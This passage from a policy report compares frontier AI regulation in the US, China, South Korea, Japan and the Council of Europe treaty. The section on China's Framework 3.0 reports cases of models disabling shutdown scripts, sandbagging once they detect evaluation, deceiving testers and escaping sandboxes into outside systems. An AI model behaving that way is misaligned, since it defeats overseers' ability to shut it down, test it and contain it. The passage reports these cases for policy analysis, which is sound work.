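A company can challenge such a letter in court, but only on narrow grounds. The 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that companies normally use to contest an agency's reasoning. A challenger must instead argue that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. A company that ignored the letter while the case proceeded would risk prosecution, since a wilful violation of the act is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

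Legion LegalTech, a small company that builds litigation software on frontier models, sued on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that giving a customer access to a model over the internet is not an export, and asked for a preliminary injunction. A week later the government withdrew the directive and Legion dropped the case, according to *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), a sworn statement by Legion's founder. No judge ruled on whether Commerce had the authority to issue the directive, so Commerce can send a similar letter about another model, and the next company would have to make the same arguments again.

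The action against Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the executive order's policy, but it does not legally conflict with the order. Commerce imposed a licence requirement ten days after Trump had disclaimed one, and the Center for American Progress calls the action a "stark contradiction" of the order. However, section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Commerce did not rely on the order, which gives it only a consultative role, and the classified benchmark did not yet exist. Even if Commerce had violated the order, under section 5(c) the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

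### The restoration and the limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic provide the models to selected trusted partners and their foreign employees, citing "progress" on safeguards. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic had restored access by 1 July. The government did not explain how it had chosen the partners or what had changed to justify restoring access. Legion was not among the partners. Its developers, apart from Rothrock, were based in Canada, and the letter had not distinguished between allies and adversaries.

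OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on the day Commerce eased the controls. It had planned an open launch but limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI wrote that it was doing this at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said that such government control over access should not become the long-term norm. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the next day.

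Officials cited no legal power for either the request or the approval. OpenAI had little to challenge in court, because a request has no legal force and the company agreed to it. To win, it would probably have needed evidence that officials had threatened to punish it for refusing.

OpenAI could legally have gone ahead, but it had just seen its main rival lose two models on ninety minutes' notice. Officials had already put informal pressure on Anthropic over Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that Anthropic could theoretically have ignored the White House at that point, and that the government's leverage was the threat of worsening an already poor relationship. After 12 June, companies also had to consider that Commerce might use its export powers.

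### The framework that the White House did not publish

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the finished text is seven pages long, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July. White House staff went through it with invited companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation did not know what it contained. The order does not require the framework's publication.

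Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mainly from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The framework defines a covered model as a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". As worded, the definition is broader than the order's cyber test, so officials might use it to examine a model for biological dangers, but there is no public evidence that they have. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and log who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions.

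The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did, but cannot recall open weights once people have copied them. The exclusion also leaves out leading Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, although a voluntary American scheme would have had little influence on their developers anyway. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that."

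Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text and related records in August and sued for them on 1 September. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework, while accepting that there might be good reasons to withhold parts of it. In September the government and Protect Democracy agreed on which documents to look for. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found. By early December the White House had not released the framework.

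The government's reasons for withholding the framework's text are hard to reconcile with its earlier statements. In August a White House official told reporters that the framework was unclassified but that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" it. In October the government withheld it partly under the Freedom of Information Act's national security exemption, which covers only classified information. Officials may have classified it in between. The government cited a draft executive order from May as the legal authority for the framework, but withheld that as well.

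Of the 30 withheld records, 28 are listed as messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was already clearing partners five weeks before it finished the framework.

Semafor's less sinister explanation for the secrecy is that the government's methods for evaluating models are so immature that there is little to hide yet. That is plausible for the tests, but it does not explain why the government would withhold the rules on how companies join and how it chooses partners.

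### The legal power behind each step

| Step in 2026 | Legal power | Who was bound | Could a company challenge it in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June: Executive Order 14409, section 3 | The president's authority over agencies; no specific statute named | Federal agencies | Hardly, since it puts no duty on companies |
| 12 June: letter to Anthropic | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations | Anthropic | Yes, on the grounds that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution |
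| 26 June: limited release of GPT-5.6 | None made public | Nobody | Only with evidence of a threat |
| 8 July: reported approval of a broad launch | None made public | Nobody | There was no formal decision to contest |
| 31 July: the framework | Executive Order 14409; no specific statute named | No company, on the public evidence | Hardly, while the text is secret and joining is voluntary |

### De facto licensing and the administration's defence

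De facto licensing means companies need the government's approval to release a model, although no law requires it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the events of the summer amount to such a system, although "no single step" created one. In Conner's view, the administration now determines which standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use the models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion on 26 June, calling the result an "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

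The label "voluntary" fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. The Commerce Department imposed a legally binding licence requirement on Anthropic, though only for foreign access. OpenAI needed no licence, but it faced pressure to act as if it did, and it launched after asking officials and waiting for them to agree.

The administration's response is that the order itself calls the framework voluntary and disclaims licensing. On this account, the action against Anthropic was a separate response to a specific security flaw, and a last resort after the company refused to cooperate. The America First Policy Institute defends the action on those grounds, arguing that officials cannot compromise on Americans' safety "so that companies can improve their bottom line". The government lifted the controls within three weeks, which gives this account some support.

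No public case shows what would happen if a company refused. The Brennan Center notes that developers can apparently release a model over the government's objections, or when the 30 days run out with the tests unfinished, but know that they might face legal and financial retaliation. If a developer did so and suffered no consequences, the claim of de facto licensing would be much weaker. The available evidence is two cases from one month and a list of secret messages. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

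As far as outsiders can see, the American arrangement lacks the public criteria, decision deadlines and right of appeal that a formal licensing law would normally have. For this reason, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the "worst version" of a licensing regime. Rothrock says that after 18 days without his company's most capable development model, he had to decide whether to move engineers from product development to building backups, without knowing what might lead the government to suspend a model again. He had also read that around a hundred organisations were getting covered models early, but could not find out whether his competitors were among them or how to apply. Conner raises the possibility that a president could give one political party's committee early access before an election and deny it to the other.

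Many of the critics still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and Conner accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. None of the federal bills that might create such a power has passed.

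The framework could also become compulsory in practice without a new statute. Liu gives the example of a voluntary cybersecurity framework that NIST published in 2014. A 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use it, and procurement rules extended the requirement to government contractors. Several states later gave companies that met such standards a defence in lawsuits over data breaches. The federal government is a major customer for AI, so it could similarly decide to buy only from developers that submit their models for review.

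## China's safety framework and its binding AI rules

China also has a voluntary framework on AI risk, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Unlike the White House, China publishes the text, and it has revised it every September since 2024. The framework covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and the abuse of open models. China's binding rules deal mainly with the content that AI services provide to the public, but officials can turn parts of the framework into technical standards and apply them when they review a service before launch.

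The framework comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful regulator of online services, data and AI. Version 2.0 appeared on 15 September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes it as the work of a broad coalition that included leading research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

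### The gravest risks in Framework 2.0

The framework's discussion of weapons starts with training data. Models learn from large collections of text that may contain basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and some systems can also look up documents while they answer. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the warning that extremists or terrorists could use such systems to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" these weapons. The framework also mentions missiles under this heading.

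One countermeasure is to exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training. That fits the drafters' account of the problem, but it does little to stop a model from looking up documents that were left out of its training data. A capable model may also be able to work out dangerous steps from ordinary chemistry and biology.

The framework says a sudden leap in AI's intelligence cannot be ruled out, after which AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. It recommends human control at critical stages of a system, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations it recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control", which would help only if the model could not disable them.

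Framework 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, according to Sheehan and Singer. It warns that a flaw in such a model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models". In response, the framework proposes better assessment of how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, and such assessment would do nothing to stop a criminal who has already downloaded the weights.

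The drafters also proposed grading AI risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists three criteria: the setting where people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Because two of the three concern use, a weaker model that runs a power station could rank above a stronger one that writes advertisements, whereas a compute threshold would rank the stronger model higher.

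### What TC260 added in 2026

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, is more concrete about loss of control. The preface describes models that have begun to improve themselves at an accelerating pace, and raises the question of whether people will still be able to foresee and control the technology's direction. The risk list now includes models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

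TC260 supports this with reported cases. Some models altered or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. Others deliberately did worse in tests once they detected they were being evaluated. Still others, trying to raise a test score, broke out of their isolated environment and intruded into real outside systems. This last description closely matches the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier, which neither California's law nor the EU's clearly required OpenAI to report.

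Version 3.0 also treats AI agents as a separate category of risk and includes a long appendix on managing them. It warns that an agent may attack a computer system on its own initiative while carrying out a legitimate task. It acknowledges that users can remove the safety mechanisms from open models and that developers cannot repair every copy. In a state television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter said the new version draws "red lines" for downloading and using open-source models. Because the framework is voluntary, nobody can be fined for crossing these lines unless the same conduct breaks another rule.

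The framework's opening principles make innovation the "first priority", so it is not a plan to slow development. On catastrophic risk, the principles commit China only to studying guidelines that people could agree on.

### What the binding rules require

China has no comprehensive AI law, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains. Companies must follow separate regulations for different kinds of AI service, along with general laws on networks and data.

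The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in China. A company or research institute that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public is exempt. Providers must obtain training data lawfully and uphold "core socialist values". They must prevent their services from generating banned content, including incitement to subvert the state, threats to national security, promotion of terrorism, pornography and false information. When banned content appears, the provider must remove it, report it and retrain the model to prevent it.

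A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, public chatbots do this before they launch. The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

The labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on AI-generated content and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for both. The CAC enforces these rules. It sanctioned the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI for labelling breaches, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The same paper wrongly presents Framework 3.0 as mandatory.

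China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, adding an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring, but it puts no new duty on developers. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, interpreted the article as a sign of continued policy attention in its newsletter AI Safety in China. The same amendments also raised fines, which matters more to companies than the AI article does.

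| Binding rules | Whom they cover | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Providers of services to the public in China | Lawful training data; content control; assessment and registration of influential services | Warning, correction order or suspension of the service; fines only under other laws |
| Labelling measures, 2025 | AI providers, online platforms, app stores and users | Visible and hidden labels | Those in other laws and regulations |
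| Cybersecurity Law, as amended for 2026 | Network operators, which includes almost any online service | Network security; removal of banned content | Up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the gravest cases; closure of a service; loss of licence |

The largest fine is close to California's maximum for one violation and would have little effect on Alibaba or ByteDance. Suspending a service is a far more serious penalty, and the CAC can do it without first going to court.

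### Whether the binding rules reach these dangers

None of these three sets of rules mentions loss of control or requires developers to assess whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Convergence Analysis reached a similar conclusion about CBRN risk in May 2024, and this still holds under the amended Cybersecurity Law.

The general wording of the rules still covers part of the danger. If a public chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, the CAC could treat the answer as content that endangers national security and suspend the service. Similarly, the European Commission would have to derive a duty on biological weapons from the EU's broad definition of systemic risk. But the Chinese measures regulate what a service produces, so they give the CAC little basis for acting against a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet, or against a model that a company runs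 only internally. The Cybersecurity Law bans breaking into other people's networks, but it was written with human intruders in mind, and it is unclear how officials would apply it to a developer whose agent broke into a network unprompted.

China's rules on the ethics of scientific research come closer to addressing loss of control. Since December 2023, they have required an outside expert review, on top of the institution's own, for certain sensitive projects. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*, these projects include developing "highly autonomous automated decision-making systems" for settings with risks to safety or health. This duty begins during development, earlier than the duties on public services. However, it would fit software that controls medical equipment better than a general-purpose model with no particular setting, and it includes no test for whether a frontier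 developer's model qualifies.

So the gravest risks appear by name almost only in documents that nobody can enforce directly. How much this matters depends on whether those documents gain force in some other way.

### From framework to standard

Sheehan and Singer argue that China is likely to turn its framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States does with comparable guidance. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that standards plans from those months included frontier risks. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for its risk-grading system.

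Sheehan and Singer give labelling as an example of a completed step, since standards in the plan have taken effect there. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the framework can hardly have produced the labelling rule. Rules on deepfakes had already required labels since January 2023, and the CAC published its draft labelling measures on 14 September 2024, only five days after Framework 1.0, so it was evidently working on both at once. Labelling also belongs to content control, which China was already regulating. A standard that required developers to test whether their models help with pathogens would be much better evidence that the route works for catastrophic risks.

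AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report in which a major standards body identifies 11 threats from AI agents and proposes eight new standards.

China has mandatory national standards, such as the one on labelling, and recommended ones, which companies may decline to follow. A recommended standard gains force when a regulator uses it to decide whether a company has met a legal duty. TC260 also issues practice guides, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as practical guidance "rather than binding regulation".

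### From standard to pre-release review

The security assessment for generative AI services is the clearest case of this, because a company that wants to register its chatbot has little choice but to follow a formally optional text. The 2023 measures require the assessment but do not explain how to pass it. TC260 set out basic security requirements in a February 2024 document, which later became a recommended national standard. The document lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. A provider has to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample.

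The same document tells providers to watch for models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. A text that regulators rely on therefore mentioned these dangers about six months before the first framework appeared. But they are in its general provisions, not in the list of 31 risks that determines what a company has to test.

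Officials and scholars expect the framework to play a part in supervision. Wen Yuheng, a law professor quoted by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), accepts that version 3.0 is not mandatory but says regulators can use it as a yardstick for companies. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, described a system of self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The EU's code of practice is also voluntary and used by a regulator, but the AI Act expressly gives it a role in proving compliance, whereas the Chinese framework's influence depends on how officials choose to apply it.

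Chinese regulators may not yet have the means to carry out the review well. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's own technical centre, said in the same state television report (reprinted by 央广网) that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails in models. Sheehan and Singer likewise judged China's standards immature and its evaluation of frontier risks behind that of the United States. The review also applies to services offered to the Chinese public, so a developer that only publishes its weights for download might never face it, although abuse of open models is one of the framework's main concerns.

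### What companies and officials take from it

Companies may act on the framework before any standard exists, because it indicates what the CAC will want next. Wen adds that following it can win customers' trust. Recent issues of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* report that the developer of GLM-5.3 released the model in stages, ByteDance set up a new safety department, and Moonshot limited Kimi's help with cyberattacks. These steps are consistent with companies responding to the government's signals, but don't prove that they did. The report on GLM-5.3 came out four days before version 3.0 of the framework, and a company that sells its models worldwide has other reasons to keep hackers from using them.

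However, AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models in late 2025, a few months after version 2.0 of the framework, and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Most developers had not yet responded to any signal the framework may have sent on this point.

Chinese commentators disagree about how much weight the government gives to extreme risks. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations, and Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called its focus on human control a "major leap". Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's own website, so it is better read as an explanation of official thinking than as an independent assessment. The think tank that tested the coding models accepted that very advanced AI might escape control,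 but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it thought such an escape unlikely in the near term.

Sheehan and Singer expect control of political content to remain the Communist Party's top priority among the framework's nearly thirty risks. Although the text comes with an official English translation, they conclude that it is mostly for domestic use rather than diplomacy, partly because TC260 released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event and not at the UN General Assembly a week later. That inference is reasonable, and a domestic purpose makes further standards more likely, though it is unclear which risks they would cover.

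### The missing AI law

A general AI law could settle the matter, but the government seems in no hurry to pass one. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the government has grown cautious about new binding rules, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) instead keeps its influence through yearly updates from the standards committee TC260.

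Legal scholars have continued to draft model AI laws of their own. One group revised its model law in 2025 to protect whistleblowers and widen ethics reviews, according to AI Safety in China. A group based at Nanjing University has since produced a third model law, and Concordia AI was still reporting on expert drafts in October 2026. These texts have no legal force, and Geopolitechs doubts that academic debate has much influence on policy.

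The binding rules completed in 2026 address narrower problems. A regulation on AI companions, for example, bans virtual romantic partners for minors. In October the commerce ministry proposed binding export controls on some AI technologies, but Concordia AI concluded that the controls would not end the release of open-weight models.

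## Laws with small fines or none: South Korea, Japan and the Council of Europe treaty

Unlike China, South Korea and Japan have each passed a general AI law. Both laws put duties on companies, but the largest fine under South Korea's law is about $21,000, and Japan's law has no fines. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written an AI treaty that will bind the states that ratify it. The treaty has no fines either. None of the three texts names AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks by models or loss of control.

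### South Korea's duties for high-performance AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials described its safety duties for frontier AI as the first in any country's law. That claim is hard to accept, since the EU and California already had such duties in force.

Article 32 of the act covers AI systems trained with more computation than a limit set by decree. The limit is 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's, and Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that systems at or above it count as "high-performance AI". The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

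The law firm Baker Botts describes a draft Korean notice that combined the computation threshold with risk-based criteria. The system must also use the most advanced technology of its time, and its risks must be capable of widely and seriously affecting people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. Crossing the threshold therefore creates no presumption that the duties apply, unlike in the EU. Because a system must meet all the conditions, the Korean rules also cannot cover a very capable model trained with less computation than the threshold.

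No Korean or foreign model met the compute threshold when the ministry presented its draft decree in September 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* and a companion report. The ministry expected future models to meet it. But the duties may not cover some of the strongest models Koreans use, including Anthropic models that took less computation to train. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, calls the threshold a blunt tool in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). It also objects that the act makes companies report on their processes when regulators should look at how the AI performs.

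"High-performance" AI is defined mainly by training computation, while "high-impact" AI is defined by its use in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can be both, in which case its operator has two sets of duties. The paper wrongly gives the computation threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second, rather than in total. That speed would be a million times the threshold for computing clusters in the 2023 US order.

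The act leaves companies to work out which risks to assess. Its list of high-impact uses mentions nuclear material, but that entry concerns AI that helps to run nuclear facilities. A developer could reasonably conclude that help with biological weapons is a risk to life that it must reduce, and the ministry could insist that it do so. But unlike California's law, the act has no clause that mentions such weapons.

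### A fine of 30 million won

The ministry cannot directly fine a company for failing to assess its model's risks. It can investigate and, if it confirms a breach, order the company to correct the problem or stop. Chambers' *A New Era for AI*, a legal guide, lists three grounds for a fine: ignoring such an order, failing to notify users about high-impact or generative AI, and failing to appoint a required local representative. A frontier developer that does no safety work therefore gets a chance to comply before it can be fined, whereas a chatbot company can be fined immediately for not telling users they are dealing with AI.

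The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Framework Act is 30 million won, or about $21,000 at the exchange rate in the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. This is roughly twice the fine for ignoring the US government's 2024 survey of AI developers, which also carried the threat of prison, as the South Korean fine does not.

The Ministry of Science and ICT has announced a grace period of at least one year before it imposes fines, so the earliest possible fine is in late January 2027. The EU also allowed a year before enforcing its rules for general-purpose models, though its fines are far larger.

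During the first year, the government has concentrated on guidance and on getting the system to work, 심 (2026) reported in October in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*. Meanwhile, the legislature has been more interested in promoting AI than in policing it, and amended the act before the original version took effect. The changes include a renamed and enlarged national AI committee, a definition of training data and a legal basis for research institutes, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

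The rest of the amendment came into force on 21 July 2026. Public bodies must now give AI products and services priority consideration, and the state must support people who have difficulty using AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Under a draft decree described in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), this group would include jobseekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region, because they may be unable to afford the best models. Six months after the act took effect, companies complained most about the criteria for high-impact AI, a category that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

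### Foreign developers in South Korea

On paper, the act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), highlights the requirement that foreign AI companies appoint a Korean representative to deal with the government. The decree limits this requirement to companies with worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won, Korean AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or a million Korean users a day.

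The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check whether they comply with the law before they launch a product in South Korea, especially if the product involves large-scale advanced AI.

South Korean regulators have also shown that they will fine a foreign company over a small matter. In November 2024, the same ministry fined Meta 5 million won (about $3,400) for failing to report an Instagram outage, according to *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The case arose under separate disaster management rules for online services, and it provides little evidence that a fine of this size would change what Meta does.

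If a foreign developer refused to assess a dangerous model, the ministry could order it to stop. The developer could ignore the order and pay a fine of 30 million won, which would be a very small loss. It would lose more in customers and official goodwill. Public agencies are now supposed to favour AI products when they buy, and a company openly defying a safety order would struggle to sell to them. A developer with no business in South Korea would not face these losses, although its open-weight models could still reach the country.

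### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, has no compute threshold and no special category for frontier models. Companies that develop, provide or use AI products "must cooperate" with government measures on AI, while universities and other research institutes are to "endeavor to cooperate", according to the official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025).

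The stronger wording makes the companies' duty binding, but what they have to do is unclear because it depends on the measures the government adopts. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the rule is high on obligation and low on precision, and it gives no court or agency the power to punish anyone.

Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Under Article 16, it must collect information on AI, analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use of AI has infringed people's rights, and consider how to respond. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information or take "other necessary measures". Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* adds that the government may publish relevant information, which would let it embarrass a company that refused to cooperate. Article 16 does not mention naming companies, so that power has to come from its general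 wording.

These investigations are weak because the act contains no subpoena power, no right to enter a company's offices and no penalty for withholding documents. The prime minister chairs a new headquarters that includes all cabinet ministers and coordinates AI policy. It can request material from public bodies and, where "particularly necessary", ask anyone else for help, but a company that declines faces no sanction under the act.

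The act mentions only ordinary risks: crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Using a model to make a nerve agent would certainly be a crime, so the government could study such a case and advise the developer. But the act contains nothing about how much help a model may give or what tests to run first. It mentions national security only as a reason why AI technology matters to Japan.

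The law's title and basic principles show that its drafters' priorities were to preserve Japan's ability to develop AI and make its industries more competitive. Nemko Digital, a certification company, describes the approach as encouraging adoption while leaving risks to existing laws. Under those laws, someone who breaks into a computer or leaks personal data can still be punished. But they mostly apply after the harm has happened, and they do not require anyone to check a model for dangerous abilities beforehand.

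The governing Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) calls for a shift from debating "more or less regulation" to "designing trust". The act requires the government to review how the law is working in light of international trends, and that review would be the natural time to add a reporting duty or a fine.

The duty to cooperate has no explicit territorial limit, so it could cover an American company that offers its model in Japan. But the act does not require foreign companies to appoint a representative, and Japan would have to rely on persuasion. Persuasion may be enough for a developer with Japanese customers and a local office, but the government has no leverage over a developer with neither.

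### A binding treaty that voluntary measures can satisfy

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its signatories include non-European states such as the United States and Japan. The convention binds governments, which must then decide what to require of companies. Under the treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024), each state must apply the convention to public authorities and to private companies acting for them. For other private companies, a state can either apply the same principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures".

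According to an official commentary (Council of Europe, 2024), states may use voluntary measures to meet the duty, which "does not necessarily require additional legislation". The commentary is not an authoritative interpretation, but it is good evidence of what the negotiators intended. A state could therefore meet its binding treaty obligation concerning frontier developers with company promises, as long as these really addressed the risks.

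Each state must declare which option it has chosen and can change its declaration at any time. In the first declarations, the EU said it will apply the full obligations to companies through its AI Act, while Ukraine said it would take other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*.

The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) disliked this compromise. It has always held that the treaty should cover private actors. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, PACE urged member states to recognise that the treaty fully applies to these actors, and it wanted to limit states' freedom to invoke national security.

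The final text does not require states to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence entirely. If a company builds a model for its customers and also sells it to an intelligence agency, the convention still covers the model's civilian uses.

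Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt too, unless developers test them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty is clearer on this point than the EU AI Act. If agents escaped from a test and broke into health records, patients' privacy would be at stake, so the research exemption would probably not apply. The state would still have to act, since the treaty gives nobody the power to fine the developer.

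The Council of Europe treaty focuses on discrimination, privacy, repression and damage to democracy. Its preamble encourages states to consider wider risks to health and the environment, but the treaty does not cover CBRN weapons or loss of control. It offers some protection against large-scale manipulation, which California's law leaves out. Article 5 requires states to adopt measures that seek to protect people's ability "to freely form opinions" and take part in public debate.

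By late 2026 the convention was not yet binding on anyone. It needs five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect a little over three months after the fifth. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified the convention in May 2026. This counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. The convention had 21 signatories in mid-June, and no other ratification had been reported by early December. Even if the other four ratifications came that month, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

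When it does, companies in the EU will notice little change, because the AI Act already applies to them. The treaty would affect an American developer only through the law of a country where it does business, or if the United States ratified the treaty and chose to regulate the developer. Ratification might make it more awkward for the EU to repeal parts of the AI Act, but the EU could switch its declaration to "other appropriate measures" and fulfil its obligation that way.

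### How much light penalties can do

The South Korean government defends its approach as "minimum necessary regulation", with a period of guidance before any fines. A good practical argument for this is that officials and companies are both new to these rules, and a company is more likely to ask for advice or admit a problem if doing so does not expose it to a large penalty. LawAI's proposal for leniency towards companies that report incidents in the EU relies on the same idea. The ministry can also correct a misjudged threshold before it fines any company for crossing it.

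Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has praised South Korea's first year as a reference for other countries, according to 심. AWS argues that differing national rules discourage investment and that regulation should build on international standards. Because AWS sells AI services and has an interest in light penalties, its approval is better evidence of the law's cost to business than of its effect on safety.

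Supporters can also point out that companies often follow official advice without being fined. In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the privacy regulator's recommendation. But that regulator can fine companies up to 3% of their turnover, so DeepSeek risked a fine as well as damage to its reputation. South Korea's AI ministry will have only a 30 million won fine to back its advice, and Japan's government will have no fine to back its own.

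Publicity has a similar limit, because officials can only publicise what they know. It works reasonably well for an unlabelled video, which anyone can see. But officials may not know about a dangerous ability that a developer found in testing and kept quiet about, and in Japan the developer could refuse to hand over the test results without facing a penalty.

The argument for learning from early mistakes is also much stronger for some risks than others. A government can adjust its rules after thousands of companies label AI images badly, but it may be too late to do so after a model helps someone start an epidemic. South Korea could keep its lenient treatment of labelling errors and set a far higher fine for the few developers that ignore an order to make a high-performance system safe. Nearly every company covered by the act would be no worse off, and the ministry would still have to warn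 a developer before fining it.

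## Company promises made to governments

Unlike Japan's AI law, which obliges companies to cooperate without specifying what they must do, the promises that AI companies have made to governments since 2023 are not legally binding. Several describe what a developer should do about weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. Few include a way to check compliance, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its promise.

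### What companies promised

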